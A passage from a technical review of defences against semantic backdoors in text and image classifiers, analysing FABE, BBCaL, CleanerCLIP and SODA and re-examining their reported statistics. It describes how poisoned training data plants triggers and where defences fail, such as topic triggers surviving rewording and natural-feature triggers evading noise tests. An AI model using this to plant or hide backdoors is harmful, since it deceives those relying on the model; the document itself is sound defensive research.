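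Liu and colleagues tested FABE on attacks that insert words, insert sentences or rewrite a text in a particular grammatical form. FABE reduced the average ASR from 93.63% to 15.12%, so roughly one triggered text in seven still produced the attacker's label. The best existing defence reduced the average ASR only to 66.61%.

They also claim that FABE makes no assumptions about the form of the trigger, but the recommended settings cast some doubt on this. A model page on AlphaNeural advises setting the diversity penalty, which controls how much the generated rewordings vary, to 0.1 against inserted words and sentences but 1.0 against grammatical triggers. A defender who doesn't know the type of trigger cannot know which value to choose.

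FABE also requires a lot of computation, since it runs a language model with seven billion parameters in front of the classifier. *Enhancing Front-door Defense with Causal Effect Maximization in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises front-door defences for their heavy computation and for how they choose among candidate rewordings. Its alternative, which also addresses triggers made of words, sentences and grammar, lowered ASR by an average of 6.4% compared with existing causal defences.

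Suppose the attacker instead labels every comment about a certain politician as toxic. A faithful rewording of such a comment is still about the politician, so the classifier still receives the trigger. In the formula, let m = 1 if the rewording is about the politician, and suppose 90% of those comments and 10% of all others are labelled toxic, whatever their wording. If P(m=1 | x=1) is still 0.9, the observed and interventional probabilities are both 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The adjustment changes nothing because the attacker now influences the label through the comment's meaning, which front-door adjustment preserves.

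A looser rewording could leave out the politician and so keep the backdoor from activating. It would also discard part of what the correct label may depend on, and m would no longer satisfy Pearl's condition. This matters less when the trigger is a style or grammatical form that some people happen to use, because a text can lose its style and keep its meaning. Liu and colleagues' results with grammatical triggers suggest that rewording would help there, although their attacker produced those sentences artificially. The claim that rewording would not help when the trigger is a topic rests only on the argument above.

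### BBCaL: adding noise to a single picture

Some defenders can't retrain a model or look inside it. They can only send a picture to a company's server and get back a label. *BBCaL* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) presents a filter for deciding whether to trust each label in this situation.

BBCaL makes seven versions of the picture with increasing amounts of random noise, starting from none, and records when the predicted label first changes. For a clean picture this tends to happen in the middle, as the noise gradually hides the content. A patch that works on any picture also works on a noisy one, so the label changes late or not at all. WaNet's warping is different for every picture and stops working almost as soon as noise is added, so the label changes early. BBCaL therefore rejects pictures whose label changes unusually early or late.

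Hu and colleagues call the noisy versions counterfactuals, and these versions do show what the model would have output for the same picture with noise added. But the noise affects the trigger and everything else in the picture at once, so the test measures how stable a prediction is and cannot isolate its cause.

Hu and colleagues evaluated the filter using AUROC, the probability that the filter scores a randomly chosen triggered picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Over nine attacks, BBCaL averaged 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on both traffic signs and a subset of ImageNet. The best of the four other detectors averaged 0.75, 0.69 and 0.67, even though some had more information. Noise was also more dependable than the alternatives. Mixing in other pictures worked better against patches, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.91 for noise, but fell to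 0.57 when the trigger was an artificial sunset style.

Hu and colleagues call three of the triggers in their experiments semantic: that sunset style, a photo filter, and a composite attack, which combines ordinary objects. All three involve manipulated pictures, so they do not meet Sun and colleagues' definition, but the results on them are the closest evidence available for BBCaL. On CIFAR-10, BBCaL's AUROC was 0.90 for the sunset style, 0.80 for the photo filter and 0.76 for the composite attack. Hu and colleagues found that labels for the sunset and filter triggers eventually changed, unlike those for patches, but later than those for WaNet, which change at once. This made the pictures harder to distinguish from clean ones.

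A green car would probably be even harder to detect. Noise obscures its colour, its wheels and the background together, and there is no separate pattern that could survive the noise or be destroyed by a little of it. The network has in effect learned that some frogs look like green cars, so its prediction should fade about as gradually as any other as noise increases. Hu and colleagues did not test this.

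False rejections are a bigger problem when triggered pictures are rare. In the composite attack, BBCaL caught 62% of triggered pictures, and 70% of the pictures it rejected were triggered. If half of the test pictures were triggered, it must have rejected about 27% of the clean ones. At the same rates, a user who submitted 10,000 pictures, including six green cars, would catch about four of the cars and lose about 2,700 harmless pictures.

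### CleanerCLIP: changing the captions

FABE is designed to remove the trigger from an input, and BBCaL is designed to detect inputs that contain one. *CleanerCLIP* (2024) is instead designed to make the model unlearn the association between the trigger and the target class. It defends models such as CLIP, which are trained on captioned images to give each image and its caption similar internal representations. An attacker can poison such a model by pairing triggered images with captions that describe the target class.

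CleanerCLIP fine-tunes the poisoned model with counterfactual captions, which differ from the originals in particular details. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), the method looks for unusually strong correlations between semantic attributes and builds pairs that contradict them. The survey reports that ASR often fell from over 90% to near-random levels, and that the method can handle semantic and multimodal triggers. This account should be read with caution, because the *CleanerCLIP* paper describes a defence primarily against attacks on images, with unknown performance against attacks on text. The survey may also be using "semantic" broadly, as Hu and colleagues do when they apply it to photo filters.

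In principle, though, this approach suits semantic triggers better than rewording or noise, because it does not have to recognise the trigger in an input or remove it. Suppose the fine-tuning data include a photograph of a green car captioned "a green car on a road", and the method generates the mismatched caption "a green frog on a road". Training the model to prefer the first caption would directly oppose the backdoor. This would work only if the data contained correctly captioned green cars and the edits happened to replace "car" with "frog". Changing "road" to "beach" would not counter the backdoor. But the defender would not need to know the trigger, since a large enough collection of ordinary photographs is likely to include some green cars.

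## 2024: finding a semantic backdoor from clean images

CARE can repair a backdoor only if someone supplies the target class and a set of triggered inputs. Sun and colleagues built SODA (semantic backdoor detection and mitigation) for a defender who has neither. SODA first tries to infer the victim and target classes from clean images and the network's weights, then uses that pair to repair the network. All the backdoors in their experiments have semantic triggers in the strict sense, because the attacker relabels some training images without altering any.

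In the threat model, the attacker can relabel part of the training set but has no access to the network and does not know its architecture. The defender has the network's weights but had no influence over its training. In the experiments, the defender's clean dataset is 5% as large as the training set. For CIFAR-10 that is 2,500 images, and a random sample of that size would contain one or two green cars on average.

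SODA looks for backdoors with one victim class and one target class, such as cars misclassified as frogs. It either reports the network as clean or returns the victim and target classes, which narrows the defender's search but does not identify the trigger. For the green-car network, the correct result is "car, frog", without the color green.

### Raising a neuron instead of silencing it

SODA measures the causal attribution of a hidden neuron x to a class c as

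CA = |E[y_c] − E[y_c | do(x = x′)]|, where x′ = ax + b.

Here y_c is the network's score for class c. The first average comes from running the clean pictures through the unmodified network. For the second, the defender replaces the neuron's activation x with ax + b on each picture and runs the later layers on the result. Sun and colleagues require a and b to be non-zero and set both to 1, so in practice they add 1 to the neuron's activation and measure how much the class score changes.

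The offset b is needed to measure the influence of neurons that clean pictures do not activate. Suppose a neuron responds only to green cars and has an outgoing weight of 3 to "frog". On a clean picture without a green car, its activation is already 0, so ablating it changes nothing and the defender would conclude that it has no influence. Multiplying the activation also leaves it at 0. Adding an offset of 1 raises the activation to 1 and the "frog" score by 3.

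CARE can miss such a neuron if it samples β only from the values seen on clean pictures. SODA is designed to go beyond those values, and it needs much less computation because it tries only one new value per picture.

### In the last layer, the attribution is a weight

Sun and colleagues normally apply SODA to the last dense layer because it is closest to the prediction. If that layer feeds the class scores linearly, the attribution simplifies greatly. The derivation below is not in their paper.

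Let x_1, …, x_n be the activations of the layer. Each class score is a weighted sum of them plus a constant:

y_c = w_c1 x_1 + … + w_cn x_n + k_c.

Replacing x_i with ax_i + b changes this score by

w_ci × ((a − 1)x_i + b).

With a = 1 the activation cancels, and with b = 1 the change is exactly w_ci, on every picture. Therefore

CA = |w_ci|,

the absolute value of the weight from neuron i to class c. In the example, the attribution of 3 is simply the outgoing weight of 3.

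The derivation holds only if the intervention comes after the last non-linear function and the class scores are raw logits. The paper fits both conditions fairly well. In their standard designs, the ResNet and DenseNet architectures that Sun and colleagues used have one dense layer, which turns the final features directly into class scores. The class scores they report for one network range from −2.55 to 1.67, so they are not probabilities, which would lie between 0 and 1. In a network with several dense layers, such as the VGG11 they trained on traffic signs, the result would depend on whether SODA changes a neuron before or after its activation function.

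One of their examples is harder to interpret because it mentions ten neurons in the last dense layer of a ten-class network, which could be the outputs themselves. If so, adding 1 to an output would change only that output, so every class would have the same attribution pattern apart from its position, and SODA would have nothing to detect. The same example also averages the class scores after the intervention without subtracting the ordinary average. In the linear case, this would give the signed weight plus a constant for each class. SODA then compares classes by correlation, which ignores such constants, so the choice of pictures would still make no difference.

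If the derivation holds, the defender needs no pictures for this part of the method. SODA computes the attributions separately for clean pictures of each class, but all those calculations would give the same weights. Sun and colleagues include the term ax to account for the neuron's original activation, but with a = 1 that activation does not affect the result in a linear layer. With a = 2 it would, because the average change would be w_ci × (E[x_i] + 1).

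The attribution is still causal in Pearl's sense, since in a linear equation the effect of raising a variable by 1 is its coefficient. But for the backdoor to work, a green car must activate some neuron, and that neuron must raise the "frog" score. The weight describes only the second step, so a neuron that responds to lily pads could have the same weight to "frog" as one that responds to green cars. Taking the absolute value also gives weights of −3 and 3 the same score, although a weight of −3 pushes the prediction away from "frog".

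In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) had already used these weights to detect fixed triggers. They averaged the last-layer weights for each class and looked for one class with an unusually high average. They attributed the high average to training, in which each picture adds a little of its own features to the weights of the class on its label. If an attacker stamps a patch on pictures of every class and labels them all "stop", the weights for "stop" accumulate features from every class.

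To measure this, Fields and colleagues divide the gap between the highest and second-highest average by the range of all the averages. They tested this ratio on 174 backdoored and 502 clean networks, without using any images. Where the trigger was a coloured polygon, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored networks and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones.

A green-car backdoor should change these averages much less, because it adds features from only one other class and from about 30 pictures. Fields and colleagues tested attacks that poisoned between 2% and 50% of the training data, and the signal tended to be weaker when the share was smaller. SODA may work better here because it compares the pattern of weights across neurons instead of their average. A few unusual weights can change the pattern but leave the average almost the same.

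### Do the selected neurons respond to the trigger?

Sun and colleagues ran a feasibility study that supplies the missing first step. They recorded which neurons were unusually active on clean pictures and which were unusually active on triggered pictures, which a real defender would not have. They called neurons "guilty" if they stood out only on triggered pictures and "benign" if they stood out only on clean ones. They then checked which neurons SODA would have picked out from clean pictures alone because of their unusually large attribution to the target class.

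Without access to the trigger, SODA identified an average of 90.3% of the neurons responsible for the backdoor and 26.7% of the benign ones across 14 backdoored networks. So the neurons that the trigger activates usually also have unusually strong connections to the target class. This overlap is informative whether or not SODA's attribution is just a weight.

The comparison method was influence estimation, which scores a neuron by how much the result changes when it is left out. It selected 76.4% of the benign neurons but only 63.2% of the guilty ones. In the linear formula, leaving a neuron out sets its activation to 0 and changes the class score by w_ci × x_i, so a neuron scores well only if it has both a large weight and a high activation on clean pictures. This favors benign neurons, which are by definition active on clean pictures, over guilty neurons, which do not stand out there.

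The labels "guilty" and "benign" are based on observing neurons, not intervening on them. A neuron may be very active on green cars without contributing to their misclassification as frogs. To show that the guilty neurons are responsible for the backdoor, one would have to silence them on triggered pictures and see whether the correct label returns. The study does not include that test, although its repair step offers indirect evidence by changing weights connected to the selected neurons.

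### Finding the target class

SODA now has a list of attributions for each class, with one entry per neuron. Most neurons in the last layer matter to several classes, so the lists tend to be similar. The target class of a backdoor may depend on some neurons that matter little to any other class, and its list should then look different.

SODA measures the resemblance with Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two lists rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. It correlates each class's list with the average of the other classes' lists. Sun and colleagues describe the result as a table with one row for each class of clean pictures and one column for each predicted class. SODA averages each column and looks for an abnormally low average.

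For example, in a made-up layer with four neurons, the neurons' average attributions to the other classes are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their attributions to "frog" in a clean network are 1, 3, 2 and 4. The correlation is 0.80. If a backdoor strengthens the link from the first neuron to "frog", raising that attribution from 1 to 4, the correlation drops to −0.13. In a real layer with hundreds of neurons, a change to one of them would have a far smaller effect.

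Sun and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on MNIST-M, a collection of handwritten digits with patches of colour photographs as backgrounds. They relabelled every 8 on a blue background as a 3. The resulting network had an accuracy of 98.2% on clean pictures and an ASR of 98.3%. These are the average correlations for its ten classes, in ascending order:

| Class | 3 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
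|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Class 3 is clearly the lowest. To decide whether it is low enough, SODA uses an anomaly index like the one in Neural Cleanse, with a cut-off of 2. The median correlation is 0.68, and class 3 lies 0.23 below it. The median distance of all ten values from 0.68 is 0.035, which gives

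0.23 / (1.4826 × 0.035) ≈ 4.4.

Sun and colleagues, however, describe the denominator as the mean of these distances, 0.053, which makes the index about 2.9. Class 3 exceeds the cut-off with either denominator, and the next lowest, class 8, has an index of only 1.5 or 1.0.

### Finding the victim class

In the second step, SODA runs clean images from every other class through the network and records each class's average score for the target class. An unusually high average marks the victim class. The reasoning is that the backdoor makes the network treat some ordinary features of the victim class as evidence for the target. If the network has learned to classify an 8 on a blue background as a 3, the shape of the 8 may have become weak evidence for a 3 on any background.

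This step involves no intervention. It only observes how clean pictures score, so it belongs to the lowest of Pearl's three levels. For the MNIST-M network, the average scores for class 3 were, in descending order:

| Pictures of | 8 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for class 3 | 1.67 | 1.08 | 0.24 | −0.29 | −1.11 | −1.37 | −2.12 | −2.27 | −2.55 |

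Class 8 has the highest score, which Sun and colleagues report as abnormally large, but the calculation in the previous step puts its index below the cut-off of 2. The median score is −1.11, and class 8 lies 2.78 above it. The median distance of the scores from −1.11 is 1.16, so the index is 2.78 / (1.4826 × 1.16), or about 1.6. Using the mean distance, 1.22, gives about 1.5.

The rule fits both steps if it uses the mean distance and omits the constant 1.4826. Sun and colleagues mention the constant for the case where the values follow a normal distribution, so they may have left it out. Under this version, class 3 has an index of 4.3 in the first step and class 8 has 2.3 in the second, and no other class reaches 2 in either. With the median distance and no constant, the first step would also flag class 8 as a target, with an index of 2.3. SODA may instead take the highest score once it has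 found a target class. The published description does not specify which rule produced the results, so anyone who reimplements SODA from it could get different answers in close cases.

Resemblance between classes could also explain the high score. The digits that scored highest for class 3 were 8, 5 and 2, which all have curves in similar places to a 3, and a clean network might produce the same order. To filter out such cases, SODA also checks the reverse direction if it finds several victim classes. Natural resemblance should make 3s score highly for class 8 too, while a backdoor should work in only one direction.

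A second network gives more reassurance that SODA does not just detect resemblance between classes. Sun and colleagues trained it on the same digits with the same target, class 3, but the trigger was a 2 on a black background. SODA identified 2 as the victim class, where it had identified 8 in the first network. Resemblance alone would have led SODA to the same digit in both. In CIFAR-10, SODA also identified cars as the victim class for "frog", though cars look little like frogs.

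### Detection results

Sun and colleagues tested SODA on 21 networks, 14 with a backdoor and seven without. The networks covered six image datasets and a range of architectures. Besides green cars, the triggers included cars in front of a striped wall (labelled "truck"), left-turn signs with a dark background (labelled as a speed limit of 20 km/h), plaid shirts (labelled "coat") and kangaroos on grass (labelled as faces). Two backdoors, in networks that recognised hand signs for letters, depended on whether the lighting was good or poor.

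SODA found the correct pair of classes in all 14 backdoored networks and flagged none of the seven clean ones, taking less than three minutes per network. The table compares it with three other methods on the same networks. For leave-one-out, Sun and colleagues replaced their attribution with a form of influence estimation. K-arm, like Neural Cleanse, reconstructs possible triggers and looks for small ones, but it directs its search towards the most promising classes.

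| Method | Backdoor found, classes right | Backdoor found, classes wrong | Backdoor missed | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 7 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 1 | 10 | 1 of 7 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 1 | 13 | 3 of 7 |
| K-arm | 0 | 7 | 7 | 3 of 7 |

The comparison with leave-one-out is the most informative about the attribution measure, because Sun and colleagues applied both in the same way. Leave-one-out found the green cars in a ResNet18 network but missed them in the larger ResNet50. A second form of influence estimation gave identical results. Sun and colleagues attributed the failures to neurons that clean pictures do not activate, the case they introduced b to handle.

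The trigger-reconstruction methods repeated their mistakes across networks trained on the same dataset. Neural Cleanse flagged three CIFAR-10 networks, two of them clean, and named the same wrong target class in each. K-arm named the same pair of classes in all three networks trained on Caltech101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories, although one network was clean and the other two had different backdoors. Both methods seem to have picked up a feature of the dataset that makes one class easy to reach. This fits the argument that Wang and colleagues' test for small triggers does not apply when the trigger is a natural feature.

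EX-RAY did better. It also reconstructs a trigger, but then compares the network's internal features for altered pictures with those for genuine pictures of the target class, and outputs a probability that the network has a backdoor. This probability was above 60% for nine of the 14 backdoored networks, including both with green cars, and below 50% for the other five. For the clean networks it ranged from 5% to 46%. With a cut-off of 50%, EX-RAY would have detected nine backdoors without a false alarm, though Sun and colleagues count it as failing on three of the six datasets. On digits, for example, it gave 46% for the clean network and 45% for one of the backdoored ones.

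### How much a perfect score on 21 networks can show

Seven clean networks are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If SODA wrongly flagged 35% of all clean networks, it would still pass seven in a row about 5% of the time (0.65^7 ≈ 0.049), so the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 35%. The 95% lower bound on the detection rate, from 14 successes in 14 attempts, is about 81%. Both bounds assume that the networks are a random sample of those a defender would meet, but Sun and colleagues chose the triggers by hand and trained all the networks themselves.

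In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether unequal class sizes cause false alarms, since rare classes could in principle have unusual weights and look like backdoor targets. They trained four more clean networks, one on 5,000 pictures of each digit and three with the number of 5s cut to 30%, 10% and 1% of that. SODA reported no backdoor in any of the four. Counting all 11 clean networks lowers the upper bound to about 24%, although five of the 11 were trained on the same collection of digits.

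False alarms should also become more likely as the number of classes grows. If the correlations of clean classes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% would fall more than two standard deviations below the mean by chance. If the classes were also independent, a clean network with ten classes would have roughly a 20% chance of a false alarm, and one with 101 classes a 90% chance. Yet SODA did not flag the clean Caltech101 network. Perhaps the correlations have fewer extreme values than a normal distribution, or the software applies a stricter rule than the paper describes. Testing a few dozen clean networks with many classes would show which explanation is right.

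Experience with fixed triggers suggests that such calibration matters. TrojAI, a US research programme on detecting backdoors, built large collections of clean and backdoored networks for this purpose. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), last-layer weights vary naturally between architectures and datasets, and setting the threshold on such a collection can refine the test of Fields and colleagues. SODA compares each network only with itself, so the defender does not need to train reference networks, but the method relies on clean networks rarely having one class that differs from the rest.

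### Deeper and shallower layers

Sun and colleagues also applied SODA to other layers of three ResNet18 networks for CIFAR-10. The table shows the results for the two with backdoors. SODA correctly classified the third network as clean at every layer tested.

| Layer | Green car | Car with striped wall | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | Found | Found | Under 1 minute |
| Deep | Found | Found | About 1½ minutes |
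| Middle | Found | Missed | About 2¼ hours |
| Shallow | Missed | Missed | Nearly 10 hours |

They explain that layers near the input tend to capture simple features such as edges, which have less influence on the output, while deeper layers capture features that affect the prediction more directly. The size of the intervention may also matter, since adding 1 to one of many thousands of activations in an early layer may hardly change the class scores.

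The middle layer is a harder test of the causal method than the last layer. Many non-linear functions lie between the middle layer and the output, so the attribution depends on the images and can no longer be looked up as a weight. SODA succeeded there with the green cars, which shows that the approach can work when the defender has to run the intervention. However, the evidence is one success and one failure, and SODA was reliable only close to the output.

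### An independent test on a different kind of backdoor

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, tested SODA's detection on more networks and got much weaker results. They trained three sets of CIFAR-10 networks, each with 14 clean and 14 backdoored networks. One set had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training at two different strengths. In adversarial training, a network learns from pictures with small changes designed to mislead it. They ran SODA with the best of the settings recommended with its code and counted only whether it reported a backdoor, not whether it named the right classes.

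They scored each detector with Youden's J, which is the share of backdoored networks it catches plus the share of clean networks it passes, minus 1. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect detector gets 1. SODA scored 0.07 on the networks with ordinary training, classifying 15 of the 28 correctly. It scored 0.14 on the networks with the weaker form of adversarial training and 0.64, or 23 of 28 correct, on those with the stronger form. Only the 0.64 is distinguishable from guessing, because with 28 networks in a set a score has to exceed about 0.3.

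Berta and colleagues added natural pictures of things that CIFAR-10 does not contain and gave them the label of one of its classes, so that, for example, fruit and vegetables counted as horses. Unlike Sun and colleagues, they did not relabel any CIFAR-10 pictures. Such an attack has no victim class. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's terms, the triggered inputs lie outside the set that the network is meant to handle, whereas green cars lie inside it. The pictures are unaltered, so the trigger is still a natural feature, but learning it does not conflict with anything the network has learned about cars.

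That difference makes the result weaker evidence about green cars, but it is still relevant. SODA searches for the target class without using the victim class. It looks for a class whose attributions differ from those of the others, and a class that has absorbed fruit and vegetables might be expected to differ in this way. In most of these networks, the target class evidently did not stand out enough, or clean classes stood out just as much. The backdoors were detectable by other means. Berta and colleagues' own method, which compares a suspect network with clean and backdoored reference networks, scored 0.86 on the set with ordinary training. But it requires the full training data and the exact training procedure, far more than Sun and colleagues' defender has.

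Berta and colleagues also planted a backdoor in every class at once. SODA then scored 0.14 with ordinary training and 0.21 with the stronger adversarial training, both indistinguishable from guessing. When all ten classes are targets, no single class is an outlier, and a test that compares each class with the rest has no clean classes to use.

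## 2024–2026: removing it from image classifiers, and how well that was tested

Once SODA has identified a victim class and a target class, such as "car" and "frog", it retrains part of the network to remove the backdoor. If it finds no such pair, it leaves the network unchanged, so any backdoor it fails to detect stays in place. The defender still has no photograph known to show a green car and does not know that colour is the trigger, so SODA has to produce its own substitutes for the triggered images. The repair experiments use the 14 networks with strictly semantic backdoors from the detection experiments.

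### Imitating the triggered images

Sun and colleagues take a clean picture i from the victim class and adjust its pixels to maximise

f_t(i) − λ‖i‖²,

where f_t is the network's score for the target class and ‖i‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values. The first term moves the picture towards anything the network treats as evidence for "frog". The second stops the pixel values from growing without limit, and λ, which Sun and colleagues set to 0.9, controls its strength. The search runs for up to 2,000 steps but ends as soon as the probability of "frog" passes a threshold.

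The idea comes from a technique that starts from a random image to visualise what a network has learned about a class. Sun and colleagues start from a car so that the picture keeps some features of a car and gains the trigger. The penalty measures the size of the pixel values, not the distance from the original photograph, so only the starting point and the early stop keep the result close to a car. They made 100 of these pictures for most networks.

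### Retraining the responsible neurons

The second step mixes these pictures with the clean data and trains for about five passes at most. The loss is

L = CE([i, i_adv], c) − α CE(i_adv, t),

where CE is cross-entropy, i stands for the clean pictures and i_adv for the reconstructed ones. The label c is the correct one, which for a reconstructed picture is the class of the photograph it started from. The first term therefore rewards the network for labelling clean pictures correctly and for labelling the altered cars "car". The second rewards it for giving the altered cars a low probability of "frog", and α sets how much that counts.

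In the slides for their conference talk, Sun and colleagues leave α out, which amounts to setting it to 1. The loss on a reconstructed picture then simplifies to

−log p_car + log p_frog = z_frog − z_car,

where p stands for the network's probabilities and z for its logits. This is the logit difference from activation patching with the sign reversed. If the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 and "car" 0.05, the loss is about 2.9, and if the two swap places it is −2.9. It has no lower limit, so training would go on pushing "frog" down long after the network had labelled the picture correctly. The clean frogs in the first term resist this, and so does the small number of passes.

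SODA changes only weights on paths through the neurons with unusually large attributions to the target class. How selective this is depends on what "paths" means. If the responsible neurons are in the last hidden layer of a densely connected network, every weight in the earlier layers lies on a path through them. Under a literal reading, SODA could then change every weight except those into and out of that layer's other neurons. Sun and colleagues also describe the adjustable weights as those "connected to" the responsible neurons, which could mean a much smaller set.

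The reconstructed pictures are there to solve a problem that clean data cannot. In the last layer, the gradient for the weight from neuron i to class c is

(p_c − y_c) × x_i,

where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and x_i is the neuron's activation. If a "green" neuron is silent on every clean picture, its gradient is always zero and its weight to "frog" stays as the attacker left it, apart from any general shrinking of weights during training. A picture that activates the neuron allows training to change the weight. This is the same difficulty that led Sun and colleagues to add an offset when they measured attributions, and the repair overcomes it only if the reconstructed pictures really do activate the neurons that green cars activate.

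### Results against five other methods

The repair reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from an average of 97.2% across the 14 networks to zero in every network. Each repair took between 14 seconds and a little over four minutes. Accuracy fell by two percentage points on average. The traffic-sign networks lost 0.3 points or less, while the ResNet50 network with the green-car backdoor fell from 87.2% to 82.2%. One digit network gained two points, but three of the rival methods also improved it, so it had probably not been fully trained on its ordinary task.

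Sun and colleagues ran five other methods on the same networks. Randomized smoothing leaves the weights unchanged and averages the predictions over noisy copies of the input. MOTH retrains the network to increase the distance between classes. NAD fine-tunes a copy on clean data and then trains the original to imitate the copy's internal activity. ANP prunes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes, and DFR retrains only the last layer. The table's averages and counts come from the results for individual networks.

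| Method | Average ASR afterwards | Networks with ASR of 15% or less | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 0% | 14 of 14 | −2.0 |
| NAD | 34% | 5 of 14 | −2.6 |
| ANP | 52% | 5 of 14 | −1.9 |
| DFR (last layer) | 68% | 4 of 14 | −2.3 |
| Randomized smoothing | 92% | 0 of 14 | −1.7 |
| MOTH | 92% | 1 of 14 | −11.1 |

The averages understate how well the rivals did, because they succeeded on different networks. ANP worked on both traffic-sign networks, on the 8s with a blue background and on the green cars in ResNet18, losing at most five points of accuracy on each. Retraining the last layer worked on left-turn signs, striped T-shirts and both digit networks. NAD removed both Caltech101 backdoors completely but lowered accuracy by 16.5 and 9.9 points. At least one rival reduced the ASR to 15% or less on nine of the 14 networks, and on six of these it did so while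 lowering accuracy by no more than about one point.

SODA stands out in the other five cases: striped walls behind cars in two networks, green cars in ResNet50, plaid shirts, and the hand sign for A in good light. A defender also would not know in advance which rival method to choose, since none of them shows whether the backdoor is gone.

These comparisons test SODA as a whole, so they do not show whether it matters which neurons SODA retrains. In their earlier work on CARE, Sun and colleagues repeated the repair with random neurons and with all the weights, and choosing neurons by causal ranking clearly worked better. They report no such test for SODA. Training on altered cars with the label "car" might remove the backdoor whichever neurons are adjusted, in which case a successful repair would be little evidence that the attributions had located the backdoor.

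### How many green cars?

Sun and colleagues do not say how many triggered pictures they used to measure the ASR, but judging by their results, there were probably seven green cars and six cars with striped walls. For green cars in ResNet18, three of the rival methods lowered the ASR by 0.2858, 0.8571 and 0.2857, which are two, six and two sevenths within rounding. In ResNet50 the reductions were five, two and one sevenths. For cars with striped walls, the figures are multiples of one sixth, including the initial ASR of 0.8333 in ResNet50.

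Fourteen green cars could also give sevenths, but then about half the figures should have been odd multiples of one fourteenth, and none was. The number of striped-wall pictures is less certain because Sun and colleagues averaged three runs of each experiment, and two pictures tested three times would also produce sixths. Small numbers are plausible either way, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues counted only 12 striped-wall cars in CIFAR-10 when they introduced these triggers.

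With zero successes in so small a test, the 95% upper bound on the true ASR after the repair is 35%, the same bound as for the seven clean networks in the detection experiments. For n independent pictures, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The next table applies this formula to other networks, using the smallest number of pictures that fits most of the published fractions.

| Trigger | Inferred number of test pictures | 95% upper bound on ASR after repair |
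|---|---|---|
| Car with striped wall | 6 | 39% |
| Green car | 7 | 35% |
| Striped T-shirt | 18 | 15% |
| Left-turn sign, dark background | 30 | 10% |
| Plaid shirt | 42 | 7% |
| 2 on black background | 43 | 7% |
| 8 on blue background | 59 | 5% |

The evidence is therefore strongest for digits and weakest for green cars, the field's standard example. Sun and colleagues probably used the same seven pictures to test both green-car networks, so the two results do not amount to a test on 14 pictures. Still, SODA left no successful attacks in any of the 14 networks. A method that typically left a third of triggered pictures misclassified could not have produced that result, so the repair almost certainly works in general on networks like these, but how completely it worked on green cars is unknown.

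ANP reduced the ASR for green cars in ResNet18 from 100% to 14%, which would be one car out of seven, so its comparison with SODA depends heavily on single photographs. ANP lost one point of accuracy and SODA lost two. This evidence is not enough to rank the two methods on this network.

As with CBD, an ASR of zero does not guarantee correct labels. The loss pushes reconstructed pictures towards "car", but Sun and colleagues do not report how many real triggered pictures were then labelled correctly. Overall accuracy would hardly reveal such errors, because seven mistakes among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would change it by only 0.07 percentage points.

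A better test would be easy to run, because the tester, unlike the defender, knows the trigger. The tester could collect new photographs of green cars, shrink them to 32 × 32 pixels and run them through the repaired network. If the network classified none of 300 such photographs as "frog", the upper bound would fall to 1%.

### Do the reconstructed pictures contain the trigger?

Sun and colleagues expect the optimisation to turn a clean picture gradually into a triggered one, so that a car should become green on its way to being classified as "frog". But the optimisation could also raise the "frog" score by giving the car some genuine features of frogs. More probably, it finds an adversarial perturbation, a slight change to many pixels that means nothing to a person but misleads the network. Ordinary networks are very susceptible to these perturbations, so a search that stops at the first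 success may end before the car has changed colour.

CARE had a similar problem, but there it also affected the measurement, because Sun and colleagues computed CARE's success rates with the reconstructed triggers. The small fractions in the SODA results suggest that SODA was tested on real photographs, so the zeros are evidence of removal whatever the reconstructed pictures look like. The content of those pictures still matters for understanding why the repair works and whether it will work elsewhere. If they are mostly adversarial perturbations, SODA is a form of adversarial training between two classes, and its success may depend on how far the damage to the "frog" score happens to spread to the real trigger.

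Several experiments could distinguish these explanations. The simplest is to compare the colour of the cars before and after the optimisation, with a clean network as a control. Another is to show the pictures to a second network with the same backdoor. An adversarial perturbation made for one network often has less effect on another, whereas both networks should classify a car that has really turned green as a "frog". The most direct test would use the neurons from Sun and colleagues' feasibility study that stood out only on real triggered pictures. If the reconstructed pictures also activate those neurons, one could ablate them and check whether the prediction returns to "car". Finally, one could repeat the repair with pictures optimised on a clean network, which cannot contain the trigger except by chance. If the ASR still fell to zero, the repair would not require reconstructing the trigger.

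Berta and colleagues provide some evidence that a natural trigger can be recovered from a network in this way, using a more elaborate method. In one of their networks, pictures of fruit and vegetables activated the class "horse". They first looked for internal features that the network confidently classified as "horse" but that differed from those of a real horse. They then trained a small image generator to produce a picture with those features, and the results looked like fruit. This network had been adversarially trained, which makes meaningless perturbations less effective, and the generator tended to produce realistic pictures. SODA has neither advantage in Sun and colleagues' experiments. When Berta and colleagues removed the generator and optimised the pixels directly, the pictures were usually less useful for detecting backdoors.

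### Removal without scoring neurons

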